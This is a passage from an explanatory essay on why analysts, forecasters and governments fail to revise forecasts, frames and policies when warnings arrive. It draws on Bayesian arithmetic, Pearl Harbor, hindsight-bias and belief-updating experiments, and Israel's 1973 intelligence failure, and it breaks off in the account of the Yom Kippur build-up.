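# Resistance to revising forecasts and frames when warnings arrive

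## Forecasts, frames, positions and what it means to revise them

Analysts, forecasters and governments often keep an estimate, an interpretation or a policy after evidence against it has arrived. Historians of surprise attack were among the first to study this resistance closely, because it sometimes led to military disasters. Psychologists and forecasting researchers studied it later. People also make the opposite error, such as acting on rumours or evacuating a city for a storm that turns away, and an account of resistance that leaves this out ends up recommending overreaction.

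A warning signal is evidence that a harmful or unexpected development is more likely than currently forecast. To say that somebody resisted a warning, you have to specify what they should have revised, which could be a probability, a frame or a policy position. People fail to revise these for different reasons.

### Three things that can stay put

A probability is the simplest case. A commuter estimates that her train runs late one morning in ten. She hears and understands an announcement that a freight train has broken down up the line, but her estimate stays at one in ten.

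A frame is the set of assumptions that determines which facts count as relevant and what they mean. Parents who think a teenager is tired from staying up late on the phone will see a skipped breakfast, an afternoon nap and a bad school report as signs of more late nights. If the teenager is in fact anaemic, the parents will notice each new symptom but become surer that the phone is the cause.

A policy position is a course of action that an organisation or government has adopted and would lose something by changing. A household example is a couple planning a garden wedding on Saturday. On Wednesday the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. They believe it but keep the garden, because the nearest available hall costs more than they can spend. Their forecast is sound, and keeping the plan may be the right decision, depending on the price of the hall and how much they mind getting wet.

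In each of these cases, an observer would see only that a warning came and nothing happened. But a second announcement might well change the commuter's mind, while more symptoms make the parents surer of their view and a better weather forecast has no effect on the couple. It can be just as hard to tell why a government didn't respond to a warning. Trujillo (2012), in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 mainly as a failure of policy, since two presidents and their senior advisers knew of the threat from bin Ladin but policy still moved slowly. The Bush cabinet did not meet to assess a draft of a new policy on al Qaeda until 4 September. Trujillo also grants that the new administration was slow to see how urgent the threat was, so the delay in policy may have come partly from a failure to revise its estimate of the threat.

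### How far a warning should move a forecast

For probabilities there is an exact standard, Bayes's rule. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help decide whether the hypothesis is true, even if it sounds dramatic.

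Suppose a forecaster gives some danger a 10% chance, then receives three independent warnings, each three times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Each warning should triple her odds, taking them from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Suppose she gives each warning only half its weight. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so halving the weight means halving the logarithm of the ratio, which is the same as taking the ratio's square root. Each warning then multiplies her odds by about 1.73 instead of 3, and she finishes at odds of about 0.58, or 37%. If she made the opposite mistake and doubled the weight, each warning would multiply her odds by 9, the square of 3.

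| | Full weight | Half weight | Double weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one warning | 25% | 16% | 50% |
| After two warnings | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| After three warnings | 75% | 37% | 99% |

Underreaction is moving a forecast less than the evidence warrants, as in the half-weight column, and overreaction is moving it more, as in the last column. The half-weight forecaster has moved the right way every time and nearly quadrupled her estimate, so she would sincerely describe herself as responsive to evidence, but her estimate is still on the wrong side of 50%.

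A forecast that puts the chance of danger at 75% leaves one chance in four that the danger never comes. A warning that isn't followed by the danger is a false alarm, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake.

The other is the word "independent". If the second and third warnings are newspapers repeating the first, their likelihood ratios are 1, the correct answer is 25%, and the forecaster who stopped at 37% has overreacted. So the size of a revision can't by itself show that someone resisted; you also need the ratios. In experiments on belief updating, the experimenter sets them. Everywhere else somebody has to estimate them, and people with different frames will estimate them differently.

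A frame can also leave out a possibility altogether, which is worse than distorting the likelihood ratios. The possibility's odds are then zero, and they stay zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio.

### Signal and noise at Pearl Harbor

The classic study of this problem is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), on the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the American research organisation RAND, examined the information officials had before the attack. The relevant pieces were scattered across several agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some of them, secrecy rules kept others from circulating, and still others were lost among reports that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Her account differs from the obvious complaint made afterwards, that the United States had the warnings and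 ignored them.

Roberta Wohlstetter called the relevant pieces of evidence signals and the rest noise. In terms of likelihood ratios, a signal is more probable if the attack is coming than if it is not, while noise has a ratio near 1 or favours some other event. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a selection of writings by Wohlstetter and her husband Albert, quotes her conclusion that the failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor came from too much irrelevant material, not from a shortage of relevant material. There was decent evidence at the time for every wrong interpretation. Earlier warnings that came to nothing had also made America less alert, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win.

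That last belief is a frame, and frames are central to the economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to the book. He warned of "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching a few familiar threats whether or not they are the likely ones.

To judge how much of this was resistance, we can look separately at the estimate, the frame and the policy, using numbers from Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018). They treated the last ten days before the attack as a Bayesian problem, using probabilities they inferred from the documents of the time.

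In late November, talks between Washington and Tokyo broke down, and a report came in of Japanese task forces gathering in the South China Sea and the Mandates (Japanese-held islands in the central Pacific). In the reconstruction, this news raises the probability that Manila Bay, in the Philippines, was the next target of Japan's aircraft carriers from 55.3% to 85.5%, and the probability for Oahu from 6.2% to 9.5%. The chance of a strike on one of the two places with American forces therefore rises from about 62% to 95%, which implies a combined likelihood ratio of about twelve. Yet staff analysts still named Thailand, Malaya or the Netherlands East Indies as the most likely targets. If the inferred probabilities are anywhere near right, the analysts clearly underreacted.

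The analysts' frame was the assumption that the carriers were in home waters. From 27 November the Americans intercepted no radio traffic that they could attribute to the carriers, and the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the ships were in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of silence, given at least one working listening station, at 0.8 if the ships were in home waters, 0.8 if they were in the open Pacific beyond range of any target, and 0.2 if they were near the Mandates. The ratios of these probabilities show how strongly the silence favoured one location over another. It favoured home waters over the Mandates by four to one. The ratio between home waters and the open ocean was 1, so the analysts could not use the silence to distinguish a fleet in port from one on its way to Hawaii.

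In March 1941, two American commanders in Hawaii, Martin and Bellinger, wrote that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaiian waters with no warning from intelligence. But an Army list of Japan's possible objectives, drawn up that July, did not mention Hawaii. Better arithmetic doesn't solve this problem. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their method can't be used to detect wrong starting probabilities, and that it gives alerts only for crises that somebody has already imagined.

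Their most surprising result is the policy. The model's probability of an attack on Oahu within seven days was only 2.5% as late as 6 December, yet the policy is to alert Oahu on 2 December, when the probability was even lower. This is because they set the loss from an unwarned strike on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert there at 0.00001. Ignoring the model's allowance for the benefits of delay, an alert is therefore worthwhile whenever the probability of attack exceeds one in 100,000.

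Blum and Paté-Cornell admit that they based those costs on their own sense of history, with no document to support them, and that changing them can shift the date of the alert. The logic does not depend on the exact figures. A decision-maker may have good reason to act on a danger she thinks improbable, so "we didn't think it likely" does not explain leaving a fleet in harbour. In a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling observes that people cannot rise to an occasion until they are sure it is one, and by then it is usually too late.

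### Why hindsight is a poor judge of resistance

"After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", Wohlstetter wrote. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this idea in an experiment, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper. He gave students a 150-word account of an obscure episode, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about how it ended. Four other groups each read a final sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

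Students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21.3% without an ending and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several episodes, and in every one, students rated the outcome as more likely when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he told students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. This is hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was without noticing that the knowledge has changed their judgment.

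The students also rated how relevant each fact in the account was, on a seven-point scale, and their ratings varied with the ending they were given. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group of students, it scored 4.28 with no ending, 5.78 with a British victory and 4.11 with a Gurkha victory.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. Both failures also examined depressive symptoms and may well draw on the same sample. The size of the bias in short written stories like these is therefore less certain than the original result of 24 out of 24 suggests.

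Even a moderate hindsight bias badly distorts judgments about whether a forecaster resisted the evidence. Suppose that each of three warnings had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 when it arrived. A forecaster who started at 10% should then have ended at 27%. An investigator who knows that the disaster happened may think each warning had a likelihood ratio of 3. He will conclude that the right answer was 75%, and he will accuse a forecaster who correctly reached 27% of ignoring the evidence.

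Pearl Harbor shows how easily this happens. According to the reconstructed probabilities, someone who updated perfectly on the warnings would still have thought an attack on Oahu unlikely. The underreaction we can document concerns Manila Bay, which is not what most people mean when they say America ignored the warnings. Japan did attack the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor, though without its main carrier force.

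There is also a selection problem, because investigators examine the warnings that came before a catastrophe and almost never those that nothing followed. Knowing the outcome can also make a failure to revise look like good judgment. If the evidence supported a 75% chance of an event, someone who stayed at 10% will still look wise the one time in four that it doesn't happen. People also misremember their own forecasts, which makes the problem worse. Fischhoff reports that people who had estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union later recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred.

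The fair way to judge the evidence is by how informative it was to someone who did not know the outcome. This requires forecasts recorded beforehand and, ideally, enough of them to test whole series of revisions statistically.

### From surprise attacks to AI progress

The question has moved between fields since 1962. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that statesmen fit new information to the images they already hold, and that this is often reasonable. In 1978 Richard Betts, also a political scientist, shifted attention from the people who gather intelligence to the people who use it. As Trujillo summarises him, the worst mistakes come from decision-makers' preconceptions, and the popular remedy of treating every threat as genuine makes people less sensitive to real ones. The psychologist Fischhoff says in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced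 his dissertation. Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, brought the problem into forecasting research. He collected numerical predictions from political experts from the 1980s on, and in the 2010s he and his colleagues ran large tournaments, with money from the American intelligence community, in which volunteers revised their probabilities as news came in. Forecasters have since applied the same methods to AI progress, where a test result can settle a forecast within months even while experts still disagree about what the result means.

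## Why people adjust too little to new evidence

Since the 1960s psychologists have run experiments with known likelihood ratios to compare how far people's opinions move with how far they should.

### Bags of poker chips

One bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 70% blue and 30% red. Somebody tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red bag?

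Each red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly blue one. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones, which leaves the evidence of four red chips:

odds = 1 × (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6, or about 97%

Subjects typically answer between 70% and 80%. The right answer after a single red chip would be 70%, and 80% corresponds to about 1.6 red chips. The forecaster who gave each of her three warnings half its weight would have said 84% here, so the typical subject gives the evidence even less weight than she did.

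Psychologists call the tendency to adjust too little to new evidence conservatism. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found it in three experiments, and it was equally strong regardless of the starting probability or the number of chips the subjects saw. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 1968) estimated that it takes two to five observations to move people as far as one observation should. People's opinions changed in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the correct amount, but too little.

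Conservatism, the tendency to adjust too little to new evidence, persisted when researchers simplified their experiments. The first experiment was certainly confusing, with four hypotheses, twelve possible observations and a display of 48 probabilities. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), a report to the US Air Force, describes the attempts to eliminate the effect. Simplifying the task to poker chips reduced conservatism but didn't eliminate it. Letting subjects choose their own likelihoods didn't eliminate it either. To test whether people avoid answers near 100% because they would have no room left to move, researchers had some subjects give odds, which have no upper limit. These subjects were less conservative than those who gave probabilities, but still clearly conservative.

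Edwards concluded that people probably know what each chip means and go wrong mainly when they combine the evidence from several. He had already proposed a remedy for military command systems, in which people would judge how probable each piece of evidence was under each hypothesis and a computer would multiply the probabilities. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, instead attributed the problem to a bias in how people report their opinions.

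Subjects may also have doubted the colours the experimenter reported, which would be a good reason to adjust less. But to justify an answer of 75%, a subject would have to believe that about two of every three reported colours were random.

In an exception to the general pattern, Edwards found that subjects usually adjusted too much when the evidence was almost worthless. Phillips and Edwards likewise found less conservatism when each chip was weaker evidence about the bag.

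### Strong evidence and weak evidence

In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people attend to the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) and neglect its weight (how reliable it is). *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) illustrates this with a coin that is biased either 70% towards heads or 70% towards tails. People find 4 heads in 5 tosses more convincing than 32 heads in 60, although 32 in 60 is better evidence that the coin is biased towards heads.

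As with the chips, they're wrong because only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. That difference is three in the short series and four in the long one, so the correct probabilities of a heads bias are 93% and 97%. The unimpressive 32 heads out of 60 are exactly as strong evidence as eight red chips and four blue ones. Most experiments on conservatism used large samples, where people adjust too little, while those that showed people jumping to conclusions mostly used small ones.

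The coin example shows that a long record with a slight lean can deserve more of a forecaster's attention than one striking week. Evidence is harder to weigh when the event is rare. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people don't recognise when two weak signs of a rare event add up to strong evidence. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance, and two independent warnings each have a likelihood ratio of 10. Either warning alone raises the chance to 9%, which is easy to dismiss. Together they raise it to 50%, but somebody who averages the two 9% estimates will still say 9%.

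*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) is the most thorough recent work on weak and strong evidence. In it, 500 people did an online version of the bag task with two decks of cards. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The experimenters varied the mix of suits so that a card could be nearly useless or nearly conclusive evidence.

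Almost everybody moved in the right direction. But participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The researchers fitted a formula to the answers, with strength measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

An exponent of 1 would mean that people responded in proportion to the evidence. Because 0.76 is smaller than 1, perceived strength rises too slowly as the evidence improves. Put back into probabilities, the formula gives these answers for someone who starts at 50%:

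| Correct answer | Answer from the fitted formula | Weight given to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 61% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

People overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, with the switch coming where the correct answer is 64%. The overreactions look harmless, but they add up. Someone who reads a hundred nearly worthless items and gives each one twice the weight it deserves can end up far from the correct estimate.

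This experiment also challenges both older explanations. Participants started from even odds and saw only one card, so they had nothing to combine, yet they still underreacted to strong evidence. A reluctance to report extreme probabilities could explain that underreaction, but not why people overreact when the correct answer is 51%.

Augenblick and colleagues explain both errors by uncertainty about how strong the evidence is. If people know that a piece of news is good but have no idea how good, it is sensible for them to treat it as moderately important. They will then react too much to trivial news and too little to momentous news. People usually have some idea of the strength, so they adjust their estimate of it only partway towards a moderate level. As this account predicts, the pattern was stronger in people who were less sure of their answers or had done fewer rounds of the task.

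The account assumes that people know which way the evidence points. If they don't, the researchers expect them to stay near their previous belief and generally underreact. A troop movement or a diplomatic note is often ambiguous in this way, unlike a card's suit.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which are strong evidence. Prices in sports betting and in options on the American stock market also moved too much when the outcome was far off, but the excess movement disappeared or reversed close to the outcome. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in those markets, so the researchers tested whether prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. But the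 traders had real money at stake, which makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory result as poor mental arithmetic.

### How general is underreaction?

The economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed the experiments on errors in probabilistic reasoning in 2019. His survey covers 500 experimental treatments, from 21 papers, with two possible states and two possible signals. He concluded, as Augenblick and colleagues quote him, that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". But they add that in the papers that showed people a single signal, the correct answer was never below 60% when both states started out equally likely, so experimenters had hardly looked at the range where people overreact.

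Bastianello and Imas (2025) point out in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* that overreaction is more common than underreaction in surveys of economic and financial forecasts. Forecasters are more prone to underreact at short horizons and when changes in the series they follow tend to last. They overreact more at long horizons or when changes fade quickly. This is close to the pattern with the cards, since today's news usually reveals more about next month than about the distant future.

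*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, tries to explain both groups of results with limited attention. The strength of a signal depends on several features of a situation, but people start from what experience has taught them to expect and adjust only for the features they notice. If that is right, we should expect people to respond too similarly to pieces of evidence that differ greatly in value, and "people underreact" is too crude a general rule.

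### Noticing that the world has changed

In the chip experiments the bag never changes, but many warnings are about a change in the situation itself, and the forecaster has to decide whether a surprising event is a fluke or the start of something new. Massey and Wu open with two companies that got this wrong. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese manufacturers turning to X-rays to make semiconductors, took this for a fundamental change and moved significant resources into the method, but the change never came. A decade earlier Schwinn, the American bicycle maker, had dismissed mountain bikes as a fad, and it lost its dominance of the market.

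The experiments use an urn of mostly red balls and an urn of mostly blue ones. Draws begin from the red urn, and before each draw there is a fixed chance that the process switches permanently to the blue urn. Subjects see the balls one at a time and say how likely it is that the switch has happened.

The right response to a blue ball depends on how different the urns are and how often switches occur. Suppose the urns are 60/40 and 40/60, with a 2% chance of a switch before each draw. If the first ball is blue, the probability that the urn has changed is only 3%. If the urns are 90/10 and 10/90 and the chance of a switch is 20%, that probability is 69%. Massey and Wu predicted that people would focus on the ball and give too little weight to the system that produced it, a tendency they call system neglect. They expected relatively more underreaction in unstable environments with precise signals,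 and relatively more overreaction in stable environments with noisy signals.

In the first study, 40 people at the University of Chicago each worked through 18 sequences of ten balls. The researchers combined three pairs of urns with four chances of a switch, from 2% to 20%, to make twelve conditions. The numbers stayed on the screen, and the researchers paid people for accuracy. After a blue ball, the median revision was 8.4 percentage points when it should have been 15.8. People underreacted in eleven of the twelve conditions, and the shortfall was largest when a switch was most likely and each ball was most informative.

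That comparison is weaker than it first looks. In the most unstable and precise condition, the median revision was 11.6 points when 23.1 were required. In the most stable and noisy condition, it was 2.2 points when 5.6 were required. The shortfall in points was larger in the unstable condition, but people made a slightly larger share of the required revision there, 50% against 39%. The study's better evidence comes from a statistical model fitted to all the answers, which showed that people gave too much weight to the evidence when the urns were similar and too little when they were very different.

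A second study, with 32 undergraduates, removed the difficulty by holding the correct answer nearly constant. One sequence, three reds followed by three blues, came from a stable system with similar urns. Another, red, red, blue, red, blue, red, came from an unstable system with very different urns. The correct probability of a switch is about 41% for both. Across all the matched sequences, subjects tended to give higher probabilities in the stable, noisy systems than in the unstable, precise ones, and 23 of 27 comparisons between conditions matched the prediction. Random error can't easily explain this, because the correct answers were practically the same.

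In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, earning nine cents for each correct prediction. This time people overreacted overall, changing their predictions 42% more often than a perfect reasoner would have. A perfect reasoner would start predicting blue once the switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy condition, students first predicted blue when the real chance of a switch averaged only 11%. In the most unstable and precise condition, the average was 90%. One blue ball in that second condition can move even a perfect reasoner from near zero to well above 50%, so the 90% somewhat exaggerates the underreaction, but this effect doesn't explain the 11%.

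People who face almost the same urns underreact when they state probabilities and overreact when they choose between red and blue. Massey and Wu suggest that people stating a probability start from their last one and adjust too little, a habit known as anchoring, while a choice between two colors doesn't allow small adjustments. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, raises the same concern about estimates of the scale of future violence. Earlier massacres in Rwanda had killed a few thousand people, and that number might have held down forecasts before the 1994 genocide, which killed 800,000.

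A fast-changing technology is an unstable environment, so system neglect should make people slow to react to precise evidence about it, such as a new machine passing a carefully controlled test that every earlier one failed. A company's demonstration is much noisier evidence. The instability of the field should then make people react too little, while the noise should make them react too much, and the experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Massey and Wu's subjects neglected the chance of a change even though it was displayed on their screens, an advantage no technology forecaster has.

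### Experts who lose a bet with themselves

One experiment complicates the idea that people underreact to evidence because they are confident. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI assistant then said that the person was more likely either over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. When the assistant contradicted a very confident answer, participants changed it more than they changed an answer near 50%.

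Under Bayes's rule, the same message should usually shift an uncertain person's estimate more than a confident person's. A message with a likelihood ratio of 3 takes someone from 5% to 14%, or from 50% to 75%. The participants showed the opposite pattern, whether or not the researchers told them how accurate the assistant was. But they were judging strangers' faces, had formed their opinions moments earlier, and had no reputation to protect. Radiologists do have relevant expertise, and earlier research cited by Kovach and colleagues suggests that radiologists give too little weight to AI advice about X-rays.

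In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock measured how political experts, who have reputations as well as expertise, revise their views. He took the likelihood ratios from the experts' own estimates. Before the outcome, each expert said how confident she was in her view of a situation, how probable an event was if that view was right, and how probable it was if the leading rival view was right. After the outcome, Tetlock asked again how confident she was in her view.

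Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view. She thinks a government has a 90% chance of falling if she is right and a 30% chance if her rivals are. The government survives, which had a 10% chance on her view and a 70% chance on theirs, so her odds should fall from 4 to 4/7, and her confidence from 80% to 36%. If she now says 70%, she has moved less than a quarter as far as she should have. These probabilities are her own, so she can't object that Tetlock misjudged the evidence.

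Tetlock's experts generally changed their views too little when events contradicted their forecasts, and came closer to the right amount of change when events supported them. The experts he called hedgehogs, who explain the world through one big idea, adjusted least. Foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, adjusted considerably more, but still too little. Tetlock sorted the experts with a questionnaire about how they think, and the difference between the groups had more to do with thinking style than with whether they leaned left or right.

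Experts who had been wrong usually had reasons for not moving. Someone who predicted that a country would break up within five years might say that:

- the prediction assumed an economic crisis, and the crisis never came;
- an outside shock, which nobody could have foreseen, held the country together;
- it very nearly did break up;
- it will still break up, only later;
- politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean anything;
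- overestimating the danger was the right mistake to make;
- improbable things sometimes happen.

Any of these defences can be true. A forecast with a stated condition, for instance, isn't refuted if the condition never held. The defences are suspicious, though, because experts used them so unevenly. Those whose predictions had failed often said they had almost been right, but those whose predictions had succeeded seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong. If near misses are evidence of whether a theory is sound, they should count against lucky successes as well.

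Tetlock found that experts also made the opposite mistake. Woocher recounts that working through detailed scenarios could lead them to give a set of possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Imagining each outcome made it seem likelier, and the experts didn't lower their estimates for the others enough. The same person can therefore give too much weight to a vivid story about the future and still revise her views too little once events have played out, particularly if she can reinterpret what happened as something her theory allowed for all along.

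## How a frame explains away contrary evidence

Parents who blame their anaemic teenager's tiredness on her phone can stay wrong for months without ignoring any evidence. They settle on the phone early, after seeing a light under her door one night. From then on, they check when she goes to bed but never ask what she eats. When they take the phone away for a fortnight and she is still exhausted, they decide she must be recovering from a winter of late nights.

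That last idea is a side assumption, something people add to an explanation because a fact doesn't fit it. Side assumptions are often true, and doctors and scientists use them often. But these parents had no reason to believe theirs until they needed it, and it lets them explain a child's tiredness whether or not the child has a phone.

The subjects who drew poker chips knew which hypothesis each chip supported but revised their estimates too little, while someone with a frame may see no reason to revise at all.

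### First impressions of a blurred picture

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, calls such frames mind-sets and says they are "quick to form but resistant to change". He didn't advise his CIA colleagues to get rid of their mind-sets, because nobody could cope with the volume of reports without some idea of what matters. He also doubts that wishful thinking explains much of the problem, since people mostly see what they expect to see, whether or not they like it.

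In one experiment he describes, psychologists flashed playing cards on a screen, including some red spades and black hearts. People identified the altered cards more slowly and less accurately. They improved once they knew the pack contained such cards, but never did as well with them as with normal ones.

In 1964, Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter projected badly focused slides of everyday subjects, such as a dog on grass or a fire hydrant, and slowly sharpened them. Heuer reports that people who started with a blurrier picture, or looked at the blur for longer, needed a clearer picture before they could recognise the subject. Presumably they made an early guess and fitted each slightly sharper image to it until the contradiction became too obvious to miss.

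The early starters saw everything the late starters saw, and more, yet did worse. A perfect reasoner would not do worse after an extra look, so this is clearer evidence of error than most historical cases provide.

Heuer writes that if the slide result carries over to intelligence work, a minister who first looks at a crisis late may see it more clearly than an analyst whose job was to follow it from the beginning. He mentions specialists on Germany who needed prodding from less specialised supervisors before they accepted that the country was reuniting. But recognising a fire hydrant in a slide is very different from assessing a foreign government, and an anecdote about Germany doesn't show that the result carries over.

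Analysts also receive their evidence in small pieces. Heuer quotes an American post-mortem on the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and produced items "in assembly line fashion". No single day's reports were enough to overturn the existing view, and nobody went back over the accumulated reports.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

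In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard tested whether people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. They gave people 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked which note in each pair was real. They told some participants that their score was 24, others 17 and others 10. Then they revealed that they had invented the scores and assigned them before anyone arrived. Participants given the high score still rated their own ability at the task higher than those given the low score did.

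The usual explanation is that people had already found reasons for their score. Someone told that she was excellent might recall how well she reads her friends' moods, and she still remembers this after the score is withdrawn. Observers who watched through one-way glass also kept their impressions of the participants. The effect shrank when the researchers explained belief perseverance to people and warned them about it.

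Cathy McFarland and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2007 with a test of social perceptiveness, and removed it by telling people that both the test and the score were bogus. So some of the effect may come from incomplete debriefing. A person who hears only that her score was false can still think the test measured something and judge herself by how taking it felt.

In 1979, Charles Lord, Ross and Lepper studied how people respond to mixed evidence. They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, while the other half held the opposite views. Every student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they introduced the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states with different laws. Half the students read that the before-and-after study showed deterrence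 and the neighbouring-states study showed the reverse. The researchers swapped the results for the other half.

Students on each side of the death penalty debate found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used, a pattern called biased assimilation. At the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become more hostile to it.

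Later research supports the finding about quality much better than the finding about attitudes. Lord and his colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, which people are poor at judging. Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the study in 1993 and again found self-reported polarisation, but little sign of it when they compared attitudes measured before and after. The original study also had no group that saw evidence on only one side. Two studies that point in opposite directions roughly cancel, so a student whose view was the same after reading both had not made an error.

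### Keeping a frame, questioning it or replacing it

Heuer suggests that analysts might suspend judgment for as long as they can. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters, nurses and military officers make sense of situations, disagrees. In the data/frame model that he and his colleagues published in 2006 and 2007, people need a frame before they can tell what counts as data. A fire commander who has no idea what kind of fire he faces can't tell whether the colour of the smoke matters.

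When a fact doesn't fit the frame, Klein's commander has three main options. He can preserve the frame by explaining the fact away, question it by checking whether its other predictions hold, or replace it with one that covers both the old facts and the new one. Preserving the frame is right when the fact is a faulty gauge reading. It is dangerous to do so repeatedly, each time for a small, separate reason, without considering those reasons together.

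Klein often cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, who had to treat a simulated patient with a blocked breathing tube. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, as did those who moved between several without pursuing any far enough to rule it out. The best trainees committed early to a plausible diagnosis, tested it and dropped it when it failed. Their advantage came from the test, which is also relevant to the case of Israel in 1973.

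### Israel and "the Concept", 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel shortly before 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the fast of Yom Kippur. Three quarters of Israel's army were reservists, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, told ministers that morning that calling them all up would take 24 hours. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones, according to the Center for Israel Education's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), a summary with translated minutes.

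The official inquiry, led by the head of Israel's supreme court, put most of the blame on military intelligence. The Agranat Commission (1974) named as the first cause an "obdurate adherence" to what officers called "the conception", now better known as the Concept. It had two parts:

- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and above all to paralyse the air force at its airfields;
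- Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

The Concept rested on good sources and was probably correct when analysts formed it. During 1972, however, President Sadat of Egypt decided on a limited war in the hope of forcing negotiations. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of Sinai under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, so he no longer needed the bombers. Shalom (2024) quotes David Makovsky's version of the Israeli assumption, that Egypt "would not start a war it could not win", which American planners had also assumed about Japan in 1941.

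Together, the two parts made almost every observation irrelevant. The Syrian army's actions could matter only if Egypt was going to war, and the Egyptian army's could not matter until the aircraft came.

In the spring, Israel began receiving warnings of an imminent Egyptian attack, some of them from a well-placed spy named Ashraf Marwan. *We Will be Two Ismails* recounts that these reports led Israel to call a costly alert in April, but no attack came. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely, so the false alarm counted in favor of the Concept and against its critics.

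According to Brookings' *Enigma*, King Hussein of Jordan met the leaders of Egypt and Syria in Cairo in September, then flew secretly to Tel Aviv to tell Prime Minister Golda Meir what he had heard. He warned her that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Israeli analysts already knew where the Syrians were, but based on the second part of the Concept, they saw no need to worry about Syria while Egypt stayed out.

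By the start of October the Egyptian and Syrian armies had massed at the front in unprecedented numbers. The intelligence branch decided that Egypt was holding an exercise like earlier ones and that Syria was deployed for defence. It reasoned that Syria was making a show of force after Israel had shot down several of its aircraft in mid-September (Gross, 2020, *Declassified*). Precedent also supported these explanations. The Egyptian build-up resembled the one in May that had led to nothing, as Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* notes, and a separate warning that Syria would attack on 2 October had proved wrong.

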